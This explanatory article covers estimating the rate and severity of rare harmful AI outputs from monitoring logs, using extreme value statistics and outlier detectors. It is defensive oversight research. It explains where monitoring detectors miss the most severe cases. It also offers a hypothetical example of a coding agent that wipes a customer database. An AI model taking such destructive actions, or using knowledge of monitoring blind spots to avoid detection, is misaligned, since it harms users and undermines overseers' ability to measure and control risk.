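# Estimating the tail risk of rare harmful AI outputs from monitoring data

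## The estimation problem and the statistics it needs

Tail-risk estimation for AI systems uses monitoring data to estimate how often a system will do something seriously harmful and how bad its worst behaviour will be. Monitoring data are records of the system's inputs, outputs and actions in use, along with any scores or labels from people or classifiers. Serious harm is rare in these records. A developer may have a million logged outputs, know of two harmful ones or none, and still have to tell an auditor what harm to expect in the next billion.

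Small probabilities matter when the number of queries is large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query, at a million queries a day, means one harmful output a day on average. To measure how much a short test can miss, they also put 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat a model's safety training). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most probable word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

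Analysts who lack harmful cases can try to learn from milder ones. Hydrologists estimate floods higher than any on record, and insurers price losses larger than any they have paid, by fitting a curve to the largest values they have and extending it. One way to apply this idea to AI monitoring data uses an outlier detector, an algorithm that ranks observations by how much they differ from the rest, without labels of harm. The analyst fits a tail distribution to the observations ranked most unusual and extrapolates. Whether this works depends on which quantity the analyst wants to estimate and whether the unusual observations are the right ones to fit.

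### Two meanings of tail risk

Writers use "tail risk" for two different quantities. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses it for the probability of a yes-or-no event. The paper assumes a catastrophe detector, a function that returns 1 if a model's action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. Tail risk is then the probability that the detector returns 1 when the model acts on an input from a given distribution. For a deployed system, this amounts to the prevalence of harm, which is the share of all outputs that are harmful cases. A harmful case is an output or action that meets a stated definition of harm. Prevalence counts all harmful cases equally, regardless of severity.

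In extreme value statistics, which is used to study floods and insurance losses, tail risk is the probability of outcomes more severe than some high level that the data rarely or never reach. Applying this definition to AI outputs requires a severity score X, a number for how harmful an output is or how close the system came to harm. The analyst wants to estimate the far end of the curve that gives the probability that X exceeds x for every x.

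If harm means a score above some cutoff, prevalence is one point on the curve. Angell and colleagues, for example, use a judge, a model trained to grade answers, to score each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. These scores are enough to estimate prevalence but would be useless for extrapolation, because a scale with five values and a maximum of 1 leaves nothing beyond the data to estimate.

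Prevalence also depends on how harm is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure probability by the number of queries to get expected incidents, using three nested definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a wider one adds answers where the model failed to refuse, and the widest adds gibberish. With 9,000 generations per model, a single failure scales up to about 111,000 incidents in a billion queries, so whether one answer counts as a failure can change the forecast from zero to more than 100,000.

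### Unusual, severe and harmful

An outlier score, the number that a detector gives an observation, measures only how unusual the observation is. An observation can be unusual without being severe, and it can get an extreme severity score without being harmful. For example, a recipe in Old Norse would be unusual in almost any log but harmless. A wrong drug dose might injure someone, yet it would look ordinary in a fluent medical answer of a kind that the system writes thousands of times a day.

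A high severity score does not always indicate serious harm. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored text from four open models with Detoxify, a classifier that returns a toxicity probability between 0 and 1. Three passages from one model scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a fictional character's murder threat, a football fan's rant about lost matches, and a report of passengers shouting at a driver. All three contain swearing. Few definitions of harm would cover the football fan's rant, yet its score is close to the maximum.

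*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines rare events as behaviour "far from typical but highly significant". Both conditions must hold, but a detector without labels can measure only how far behaviour is from typical. Significance also has no ready-made measure here, whereas river levels are measured in metres and insurance losses in money. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating how often a population of users will draw policy violations from a language model, starts from the premise that no natural measure of distance from a violation exists, so it constructs one. An encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, places each exchange in a space, and the method scores the exchange by how close it is to the region of failures. The geometry of that space varies with the attack strategy and the turn of the conversation, so equal distances may not mean equal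 danger.

### What counting can establish

Suppose reviewers have checked n outputs and found no harmful case. If every output has the same probability p of harm, independently of the others, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications, and gave it for n above 30.

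A million clean outputs are therefore consistent with up to three harmful outputs per million, or 3,000 in the next billion, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one in a billion, reviewers would need three billion clean outputs. The Alignment Research Center worries about catastrophes so improbable that even billions of samples might contain none. A few harmful outputs raise the bound only modestly, to about 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

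Only outputs that someone has checked count towards n, and the rest are missing data. If the developer logged a million outputs and reviewers checked a random 10,000 of them and found none harmful, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300,000 harmful outputs in the next billion.

The bound is also poorly suited to further calculations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% bounds adopted out of caution can backfire in later predictions and decisions. They recommend stating prior information openly and carrying the full range of uncertainty forward. Suppose a developer looks for twenty kinds of harm in the same n outputs and finds none. Adding the twenty separate bounds gives 60/n, but applying the rule of three to all twenty kinds together gives 3/n, because none of the outputs contains any of them. *Exploring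 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes a similar problem in drug safety, where companies use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that were not seen in trials and surfaced only after launch. The resulting figure can be higher than the real frequency.

When harm takes several steps, the unit of counting needs to be chosen carefully. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task, and counts each try at one milestone as an attempt. Testers start the agent at each milestone ten times, and it fails all forty times. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these results are enough to certify, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones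 it has passed, the same results certify that limit for only 10 attempts.

Counting harmful outputs also discards information about near misses. Two systems with a million clean outputs each get the same bound, even if one came close to producing a harmful output fifty times and the other never did. An analyst with a severity score can distinguish the two systems.

### Peaks over threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method models only the observations above a high threshold. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied it to Danish fire insurance data to estimate how large an extreme loss might be. His data contained 2,156 losses above one million kroner, but only six fell between 50 and 200 million, the layer he wanted to price. A curve fitted to all 2,156 losses would follow the many small ones and could be badly wrong about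 the large ones.

The analyst begins by scoring every output and choosing a threshold u. Simple counting gives ζ, the share of outputs with scores above u. Each observation above u is an exceedance, and its score minus u is its excess. The analyst then fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the excesses, commonly by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the parameters under which the observed excesses would have been most probable. Multiplying the share above u by the fitted chance of going further gives the tail formula, for any x above u:

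P(X > x) = ζ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the severity score of a randomly chosen output and x is the level of interest. The positive scale parameter σ sets how far the excesses typically spread, in the units of the score. The shape parameter ξ determines how fast the tail decays. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and the probability falls only as a power of x. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes ζ·exp(−(x − u)/σ), an exponential decline. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u − σ/ξ. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) add that for positive ξ the moments of order 1/ξ and above do not exist. If ξ is 1 or more, the distribution therefore has no finite mean, and the average severity in the logs would not converge as the logs grew.

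The GPD is justified by a theorem from the mid-1970s. Balkema, de Haan and Pickands showed that, for a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the excesses approaches a GPD as the threshold rises. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note that a large majority of well-known distributions belong to this class. They compare the theorem to the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal distribution for averages.

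Suppose 1% of outputs exceed u, so that ζ = 0.01, and the fit gives ξ = 0.2 and σ = 1. The chance that an output exceeds u + 10 is 0.01 × (1 + 0.2 × 10)^(−5) = 0.01 × 3^(−5), or about 41 in a million. A log of a million outputs should contain about 41 of these, so the developer can check the estimate by counting. The chance that an output exceeds u + 30 is 0.01 × 7^(−5), or about 0.6 in a million. The log probably contains no such output, but the next billion outputs should contain about 595. At this level the analyst is extrapolating beyond the log, and the estimate depends heavily on ξ. The table shows this dependence with ζ = 0.01 and σ = 1 held fixed.

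| Shape ξ | Chance of exceeding u + 10, per million outputs | Expected number above u + 30 in a billion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.45 | about 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 595 |
| 0.3 | 98 | about 4,640 |

Raising ξ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the estimated probability of exceeding u + 10 tenfold and the estimated probability of exceeding u + 30 almost five hundredfold.

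Analysts can check a GPD fit by raising the threshold. When the GPD holds above u, moving the threshold to a higher v leaves ξ unchanged and changes the scale to σ + ξ(v − u) (Scarrott and MacDonald, 2012, *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification*). In the example, a threshold of u + 5 doubles the scale to 2 and cuts the share of exceedances to about 0.03%, but the chance of exceeding u + 10 is still 41 in a million. If the estimate of ξ from real data keeps drifting as the threshold rises, by more than sampling noise can explain, the GPD does not yet describe the tail.

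### What the formula assumes

Engelke and colleagues conclude that any guarantee about a region without data must rest on assumptions. The most basic assumption for peaks over threshold is that severity defines the exceedances. The theorem applies to all observations with scores above u, or to a sample of them in which a score far above u has the same selection probability as one just above it. An outlier detector selects on unusualness, so it may miss severe outputs that look ordinary and include mild ones that look odd. The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting set will follow a GPD with the right ξ.

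The threshold must also be high enough for the limit to be a fair approximation, but low enough to leave exceedances to fit. McNeil concedes that the theory gives no guidance on where to put it. Scarrott and MacDonald use daily rainfall at Fort Collins to show how much the choice can matter. A threshold of 0.395 inches leaves over 1,000 exceedances and gives an estimated ξ of 0.21; a threshold of 1.2 inches leaves 138 and gives an estimate of 0.003. Both thresholds are defensible on the usual diagnostic plot. In the table above, that is roughly the difference between 41 in a million and 0.45 in a million. They also note that extreme and ordinary events often have different causes, which seems a serious worry for AI outputs. Casual rudeness and working instructions for a poison need not come from the same failure, so a thousand examples of rudeness may not help estimate the risk of poison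 instructions.

A further assumption is that the population is stable. McNeil corrected his losses for inflation and assumed that they were all of the same general type. For monitoring data, the model, its users and the scoring method must stay the same between the log and the forecast, and a single model update can break this assumption. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a query could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues similarly assume that success rates in deployment are no higher than in testing, and they state that their tests do not check this.

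Finally, the scores should be close to independent of one another. McNeil looked for clusters of large losses in time and found no sign of them. In monitoring data, one user who finds a working attack and repeats it all afternoon would produce a cluster of high scores. *Modelling Time Series Extremes* (Chavez-Demoulin and Davison, 2012) reviews the separate methods needed for dependent extremes.

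An analyst who wants a tail estimate from monitoring data thus has to score the outputs for severity, select the observations to fit, fit the GPD, and extrapolate to severity levels and output volumes beyond the log. The first two steps take hydrologists little work, since the gauge measures severity and every flood above the threshold goes into the fit. For AI outputs, someone has to design the severity score, and if an outlier detector selects the observations, it uses a criterion other than severity.

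## How outlier detectors choose the observations

An outlier detector works without examples of harm, so it must assume where the important observations lie. *Sparse Representation of Multivariate Extremes with Applications to Anomaly Detection* (Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon, 2015) states the usual assumption that a data set contains a small number of anomalies, which come from a different distribution than the vast majority and fall where the majority's distribution has low probability. This suits a camera inspecting factory parts, since a cracked part usually comes from a fault in the process. It suits an AI system less well, because the same model, with the same weights, produces both harmful and harmless answers. Detectors also measure low probability in different ways, and the choice of measure can change which observations enter a tail fit.

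### From logs to features

Detectors work on numbers, so the analyst first turns each output or action into a list of numerical features. For agents, these can be counts from the logs, such as commands run, files changed or minutes taken. For text, they can be the hundreds of numbers that an encoder produces for each answer, or the probability that a language model assigns to the words.

Suppose a coding agent has finished eleven sessions, and the analyst records how many commands it ran and how many files it changed in each. Four sessions were short jobs: (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3). Four were long jobs: (27, 27), (27, 33), (33, 27) and (33, 33). The other three were a bulk rename (3, 6), a library update (18, 20) and a debugging session (36, 20). The only harm occurred in the short job with three commands and two files, when one of the commands wiped a customer database.

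On these two features the deletion looks like any other short job, so no detector can single it out. If the analyst adds the number of database rows deleted as a third feature, the deletion session becomes the most unusual one, but someone has to think of deleted rows beforehand. Similarly, an encoder that groups texts by topic and style would probably put an answer with the wrong drug dose right next to one with the correct dose.

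### Distance from the centre and from neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation lies from the average, taking into account how much each feature varies and how the features move together. For an observation x it is

D(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

where m is the mean of the data and S is the covariance matrix. The average session here has 17 commands and 16 files. The debugging session gets the highest distance, 2.73, because it breaks the pattern that sessions with more commands change more files. The library update gets the lowest, 0.65. It lies close to the average, although no other session looks like it.

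This detector assumes that ordinary observations form a single cloud around a centre. Hyndman and Frazier (2026) explain in *Anomaly detection using surprisals* that ranking by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking by low probability density when the data have one peak and an elliptical shape. The two rankings differ when the data are skewed or have several peaks.

The Mahalanobis distance also has an upper limit, because an extreme observation pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the covariance. With n observations and a covariance computed by dividing by n, no distance can exceed √(n − 1), which is 3.16 for eleven sessions. If deleted rows were added as a third feature, the deletion would score 3.16 whether it removed one row or 40,000. Estimates of the mean and covariance that resist outliers reduce this problem, but the limit shows that an outlier score is not a reliable measure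 of severity.

Nearest-neighbour detectors score each observation by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, so an observation far from the others is unusual even if it lies near the centre of the data. With k = 2, the library update now ranks highest, at 15.8. The scores depend on the features' units. If the analyst counted kilobytes changed instead of files changed, the neighbours could change completely, whereas the Mahalanobis distance stays the same when a feature is rescaled.

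Neighbour distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. Engelke and colleagues approximate the chance that another observation falls within a small distance δ of a point as f·C·δ^p, where f is the density at the point, p is the number of dimensions and C is a constant that depends only on p. The typical distance to a neighbour is therefore proportional to f^(−1/p). In two dimensions, neighbours in a region 100 times less dense are 10 times further away. In 768 dimensions, a plausible length for a text encoding, they would be only 0.6% further away. Real data usually vary in fewer directions than they have features, and with 20 effective dimensions the neighbours would be 26% further away.

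The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around an observation with the density around its neighbours. The calculation has three steps:

1. The reachability distance from x to a neighbour o is the distance between them, or the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour if that is larger.
2. The local density of x is 1 divided by the average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours.
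3. The LOF is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of x.

An LOF near 1 means that an observation is about as crowded as its neighbours. With k = 2, the bulk rename has an average reachability distance of 3.08, compared with 1 for its two neighbours, both short jobs, so its LOF is 3.08. The library update is much further from everything, but its LOF is only 2.27 because its nearest neighbours are long jobs that lie 6 apart. Using LOF therefore assumes that whether an observation counts as far away depends on how spread out its neighbours are.

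| Session (commands, files) | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to second neighbour | LOF | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (36, 20) | **2.73** | 11.4 | 1.6 | **9.6** |
| Library update (18, 20) | 0.65 | **15.8** | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Bulk rename (3, 6) | 1.05 | 3.2 | **3.1** | 1.8 |
| Deletion (3, 2) | 1.13 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Other short jobs | 1.06 to 1.14 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
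| Long jobs | 0.92 to 1.94 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 to 6.1 |

The highest score in each column is in bold. The last column belongs to the autoencoder, described below.

The choice of k can matter as much as the choice of detector. Hyndman and Frazier simulated 990 values in two groups and placed ten anomalies in the gap between them. LOF with k = 50 found about half of the anomalies. In a preliminary run with k = 5 and k = 10, it found almost none, because the anomalies were one another's nearest neighbours and looked like a small group of their own. A detector that measures distance from the median found none. The failure with small k could easily occur in monitoring data, because if one user repeats a working attack thirty times, the thirty harmful outputs will be one another's nearest neighbours.

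### Cuts, boundaries and reconstructions

The isolation forest, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, separates observations with random cuts. To build a tree, the algorithm picks a feature at random, picks a cutting point at random between that feature's lowest and highest values, divides the observations there, and repeats on each side until every observation stands alone. The number of cuts needed to isolate x is its path length h(x). Averaging over many trees gives the outlier score:

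s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here E[h(x)] is the average path length of observation x across the trees, n is the number of observations used for each tree, and H(n − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). c(n) is the expected path length in a random tree, so an observation whose average path length equals c(n) scores 0.5, and one that needs very few cuts scores close to 1. For eleven sessions, c(n) is 4.04, and a session isolated after two cuts on average would score 0.71.

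The method assumes that unusual observations are easy to separate from the rest. Random cuts tend to land in wide gaps, which helps isolate both the debugging session and the library update. Observations at the edge are easier to isolate, so a single cut between 33 and 36 commands is enough for the debugging session. The library update has other sessions on both sides and needs at least two cuts. Two cuts could also isolate the deletion, but each would have to land in a gap one unit wide.

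A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bulk of the data. It measures the similarity of two observations with a kernel, often exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between them and w is a width the analyst chooses. An observation falls outside the boundary if its weighted average similarity to the training data is below a cutoff. The algorithm chooses the weights and the cutoff together, and a parameter ν caps the share of training observations left outside.

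The result then depends entirely on the kernel's width. At ν = 1 all the weights are equal, which makes the calculation easy to follow. With a width of 3, the library update is the most unusual of the eleven sessions, because no other session is within the kernel's reach. With a width of 20, it is the most typical, because the kernel reaches both the short and the long jobs. The analyst has no labels to decide between these two answers.

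An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each observation into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. The observation's outlier score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. The assumption is that a network trained mostly on ordinary data will rebuild ordinary observations well and unusual ones badly. The simplest version, a linear network that compresses the two features into one number, learns the straight line that best fits the sessions, and the error is the distance from that line. The debugging session again has the highest score, 9.6. The library update lies close to the line and scores 2.3, less than some of the long jobs.

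Goix and colleagues distinguish extreme observations that are abnormal from those that are merely extreme, which none of these scores does directly. Their method records which features tend to be large at the same time, and treats an extreme observation as suspicious when its combination of large features is rare. If sessions with many commands usually change many files, a session with 300 commands and 300 changed files would be large but ordinary, while one with 300 commands and a single changed file would be suspicious. They recommend this method where false alarms are expensive, as in aircraft maintenance.

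### The contamination setting

All these detectors rank the outputs, and the contamination setting determines how many are flagged. If the analyst sets it to 1%, the detector flags 10,000 outputs in a log of a million, whether the log contains no harmful cases or 50,000. The number of flagged outputs therefore does not estimate prevalence. Hyndman and Frazier make a related point about their own rank-based method, which flags the same number of observations whichever density the analyst assumes, even when the choice of density changes which observations are flagged.

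When each detector is set to flag one of the eleven sessions, the Mahalanobis distance flags the debugging session, the neighbour distance flags the library update, and LOF flags the bulk rename, all of which are harmless. Raising the setting is a poor remedy, since the Mahalanobis detector flags the deletion only when it flags six of the eleven sessions.

If the analyst then fits a tail to the flagged observations, the contamination setting also controls how many observations the fit can use. This setting does not replace the severity threshold used in the peaks-over-threshold method.

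### Fitting the tail to the outlier score

An analyst can combine an outlier detector with a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) in two ways. The first, which can be called the score-tail design, fits the GPD to the outlier scores themselves. The second uses the detector only to select cases, gives each selected case a separate severity score, and fits the GPD to those severity scores. Both use the same log and much the same software, but they estimate different probabilities.

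Hyndman and Frazier work out the score-tail design in detail. Their outlier score is the surprisal, s = −log f(y), where f(y) is the probability density a model assigns to observation y. The analyst computes the surprisal of every observation, sets a threshold u exceeded by the top share β of them (10% in most of their examples), and fits a GPD to the excesses over u. The tail formula of the previous section, with surprisal in place of severity and β in place of ζ, gives p, the chance of a surprisal at least as large as s. An observation counts as an anomaly if p is below a chosen level such as 1%.

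The method can work even with a poor model of the data. In one test, Hyndman and Frazier drew 1,000 values from a normal distribution and computed surprisals with a Student t density, which has heavier tails. Tail probabilities taken directly from the t density were far too large, but a GPD fitted to the 100 largest surprisals gave probabilities close to the true ones. The assumed density must still be low in the same places as the real one, which may not hold if the data are skewed or have several groups and the model does not allow for it. As a check, they suggest computing surprisals under two plausible models and seeing whether the same observations have the largest surprisals.

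The probability p therefore remains valid under a bad choice of density, but the shape parameter ξ can change with the density. For data from a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, surprisals have ξ = 2 when computed with a normal density and ξ = 0 when computed with a t density with four degrees of freedom. An analyst who read ξ as the heaviness of the tail of harm would conclude from the same logs that harm has no finite mean under the first density and an exponentially declining tail under the second.

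When they applied the detector to French death rates from 1816 to 1999, it picked out cholera outbreaks, the Franco-Prussian War, both world wars and the Spanish flu. When they applied it to Test cricket, it picked out Shaun Pollock, a South African all-rounder who finished 39 of his 156 innings without being dismissed, compared with the model's prediction of about 14. The French anomalies were disasters because the feature was the death rate, which already measures harm. But the density they used is symmetric, so an unusually low death rate would score as high as an equally unusual high one.

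Other versions of the score-tail design set alarm thresholds. Engelke and colleagues describe a 2017 algorithm by Siffer and colleagues that fits a GPD to the tail of a single stream of numbers and updates the alarm threshold as new data arrive. Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, fit a GPD to the outlier scores of normal items only, above their 90th percentile, and solve for the threshold that a normal item would exceed with probability q:

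threshold = u + (σ/ξ)((q/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1)

where ζ is the share of normal items above u. They use it to compare detectors on photographs of industrial products, with q = 0.01. Here q is a nominal false-alarm rate, so the fitted tail describes the good items and contains no information about how bad the defects are. Making q very small does not make the detector better at finding serious defects either. On images of pills, an overly strict q raised the threshold so far that the share of defective area detected fell below 70%.

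Every version estimates the chance that an observation's outlier score will reach a given level. A tail fitted to the eleven sessions' scores could estimate how often the agent will produce a session at least as odd as the debugging session, but not how often it will wipe a database.

### Using the detector as a filter

The filter design aims at the quantity an auditor wants. The detector flags a share of the log, reviewers or a judge model give each flagged case a severity score X, and the analyst fits a GPD to the scores above a high threshold. What this fit estimates directly is the chance that X exceeds x among flagged cases. To get from there to all outputs, the analyst needs both terms of

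P(X > x) = P(flagged) · P(X > x | flagged) + P(not flagged) · P(X > x | not flagged)

The contamination setting fixes P(flagged), and the GPD gives the probability that a flagged output is more severe than x. The same probability for unflagged outputs is unknown, because nobody has scored them. Leaving them out of the estimate amounts to assuming that the detector has caught every case more severe than x. That assumption is false in the coding example, where the reviewers would score a debugging session, a library update or a bulk rename and find nothing wrong. The detector may also flag some levels of severity more often than others, which can distort the tail fitted to the flagged cases.

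If a judge model can easily score every output for severity, the analyst can select on severity directly and doesn't need a detector. A detector saves work only when scoring severity is laborious, for instance because an expert has to read a long agent log. In that case, finding out what the detector missed is also laborious.

### Proposals for AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the full filter design to AI misbehaviour, from running the detector to scoring severity and fitting the tail. The closest proposals include only some of these steps.

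*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) adds heavy tails to a model of an AI-assisted business. The example is a hypothetical delivery company whose three stages are forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. When AI takes over a stage, Perrier replaces that stage's distribution with a mixture that usually gives better results than before but has a small probability (2% for forecasting) of drawing from a separate failure distribution. The paper calls the ordinary part a "lookalike" because it is borrowed from similar technologies for which data exist.

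In one simulation, full use of AI cut the chance of a total cost above 30 from 17% to 5%, but raised the average cost in the worst 5% of cases from about 50 to 63. Perrier reads this as a trade-off between routine improvement and catastrophic failure. But the trade-off follows from the assumed failure distributions, and the results are sensitive to modelling choices. In a second simulation with a different structure, full use of AI raised the average cost instead of lowering it. One of the assumed tails is also not heavy, since rare forecasting failures average 3.74 in size while ordinary forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 10. An appendix suggests asking a language model to invent sample failures until real logs are available, but this would only check the assumed distributions against other assumptions.

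*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. In its model, a control parameter, which might represent computing resources or the intensity of attacks, fluctuates near a critical value. The loss is zero until the parameter crosses that value, when the system jumps to a new state and the loss grows as a power of the distance past it. The probability of a large loss then equals the probability that the parameter goes far enough past the critical value, which Perrier matches to a GPD.

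In this argument, the tail shape of the loss depends on the tail shape of the parameter. If the loss is proportional to the distance past the critical value, and that distance has an exponential distribution, the loss is exponential too and ξ is 0. A heavy tail requires either a heavy-tailed parameter or a loss that grows faster with the distance. The paper has no data on either, and it does not identify a real parameter in an AI system that has such a critical value. Neither of Perrier's papers uses an outlier detector.

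*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) is closer to monitoring practice. It proposes an external monitor that predicts a deployed AI system's next interaction, then computes a surprise score, −log of the probability it had given to what happened. This score is the surprisal again, conditional on the history so far. The paper states that "Surprise is not itself a risk label", so a high score only marks an interaction for further investigation.

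A separate step produces CENTRY's risk ratings by inferring hidden risk levels for the system's data, hardware and model from the whole interaction history. To tie these hidden levels to real risks, Banerjee and Raju propose training on a database of interactions whose causes are supported by experiments, audits or incident reports. The method therefore still needs labels to turn unusualness into risk. The paper also defines risk as expected harm, which is an average over outcomes, rather than as the probability of outcomes beyond a high level. Banerjee and Raju describe the paper's worked case as an illustrative example.

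### The case for unsupervised selection

Outlier detectors are attractive because they need only the log, so developers can use them from the first day of deployment. A classifier for harmful outputs needs examples of harm, and a developer with two known cases in a million has almost none. For a reviewer with time to read 500 sessions, a detector at least provides an order in which to read them.

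Classifiers and checklists also cover only the harms that someone listed. A detector can bring damage that fits no category in the developer's policy to the top of the list, if it leaves a trace in the features. Detectors can also find odd combinations of values that are unremarkable on their own. In the cricket data, the second most anomalous player was Trent Boult of New Zealand. Sixteen other batters with at least 20 innings had a higher share of undismissed innings, so a simple cutoff on that share would not have singled him out. He stood out once the model took his scoring and the year of his debut into account. Similarly, reading a password file might be unremarkable for an agent doing system administration but very odd for one formatting a spreadsheet.

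Outlier detectors are useful for discovering new kinds of harm because a reviewer needs to find only one example of each. If a detector flags 500 sessions and finds one such example, it matters little that the other 499 are harmless or that the detector missed fifty similar cases. Missed cases matter much more when estimating tail risk, because the estimate depends on how many there were and how severe they were.

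## How the choice of observations biases the estimate

When a detector misses harmful cases, the error in the tail estimate depends on how the missed cases differ from the ones it caught. If the detector misses mild and severe cases at the same rate, the analyst gets the number of harmful cases wrong but the shape of the tail right. Both are wrong if it misses severe cases at a higher rate, and the error grows as the analyst extrapolates further.

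### The selection probability

The selection probability s(x) is the chance that an output of severity x enters the set used for the tail fit. In the filter design, where reviewers score only flagged outputs, it is the chance that the detector flags an output of that severity. If severity has density f(x) across all outputs, the flagged outputs above the threshold u have density

g(x) = s(x) f(x) / ∫ᵤ^∞ s(t) f(t) dt

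The analyst fits the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to draws from g, although the quantity of interest is the tail of f.

If s(x) equals a constant c for every x above u, then c cancels and g has the same shape as the density of all exceedances, so only the rate changes. For example, a detector that catches a fifth of the exceedances at every severity gives the right ξ, but every estimated exceedance rate is a fifth of the true rate.

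In general, the analyst multiplies the fitted tail by the share of all outputs that the detector flagged and the reviewers scored above u. Even if the fit is perfect, the estimated chance of exceeding x is then

∫ₓ^∞ s(t) f(t) dt = P(X > x) · E[s(X) | X > x]

The last factor is the average selection probability among outputs more severe than x, which is the detector's recall (the share of cases it flags) in that part of the tail. A recall of 90% over all harmful cases is weak evidence of high recall beyond x if most of those cases are mild. The estimate depends on the recall beyond x, but the log may contain no cases that severe from which to measure it.

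### Detection that falls with severity

A detector could plausibly catch a smaller share of the worst cases than of milder ones. A competent answer about making a poison may be harder to detect than a muddled, far less dangerous one, because it may read like a chemistry textbook while the muddled one may read strangely. Some detectors, such as the method of Goix and colleagues, are also designed not to flag the most extreme observations automatically. Using such a detector as a filter could remove the cases that matter most for fitting the tail.

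Suppose that the chance of an exceedance going beyond x is (x/u)^(−3), which is a GPD with ξ = 1/3 and σ = u/3. Suppose also that the detector catches every case right at the threshold, half of those at 2u and a tenth of those at 10u, so that s(x) = u/x. The steps are:

1. The true density of the exceedances is 3u³/x⁴.
2. Multiplying by u/x gives 3u⁴/x⁵.
3. The integral of this from u to infinity is 3/4, so the detector catches three quarters of the exceedances.
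4. Dividing by 3/4 gives 4u⁴/x⁵, the density that belongs to (x/u)^(−4).

The flagged cases follow a GPD with ξ = 1/4 instead of 1/3. Among all exceedances, the true chance of going beyond 10u is 1 in 1,000, but the estimate is 0.75 × 10^(−4), or 75 in a million, which is about 13 times too low. At 100u, the estimate is 133 times too low.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because the flagged cases follow a GPD exactly and the estimate of ξ stays at 1/4 however high the analyst raises the threshold. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.16 to 0.34 with 750 flagged exceedances, which just includes the true value, and from 0.241 to 0.259 with 75,000, which excludes it.

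*Tail product-limit process for truncated data* (Benchaira, Meraghni and Necir, 2015) gives the general rule for heavy tails. In its setting, each value X comes with a random limit Y and enters the data only if it does not exceed Y. If X has shape γ₁ and Y has shape γ₂, the recorded values have shape γ₁γ₂/(γ₁ + γ₂). The selection probability at x is the chance that Y is at least x. Detection falling as u/x corresponds to γ₂ = 1, so with γ₁ = 1/3 the rule again gives (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4.

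The bias can also be corrected if each value X is independent of the limit Y above which it would be hidden, and the analyst knows Y for every recorded value. For a detector, Y would be how severe each flagged case could have become before the detector missed it, which detectors don't report. Even when the limits are known, the correction is noisy. In simulations with 2,000 values and a true shape of 0.6, the root-mean-square error was 0.11 when the limits hid 10% of the values and 0.23 when they hid 30%.

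Without that extra information, we can estimate only the product s(x)f(x) from the flagged cases, and many pairs of s and f have the same product. For example, a detector might flag 750 exceedances in a log of a million outputs, with severities that follow (x/u)^(−4). There could have been 750 exceedances, all of them caught, or 1,000 that followed (x/u)^(−3), of which the detector caught a fraction u/x at each severity. No test on the flagged severities can distinguish these two cases, yet in the next billion outputs about 75 would exceed 10u in the first case and about 1,000 in the second.

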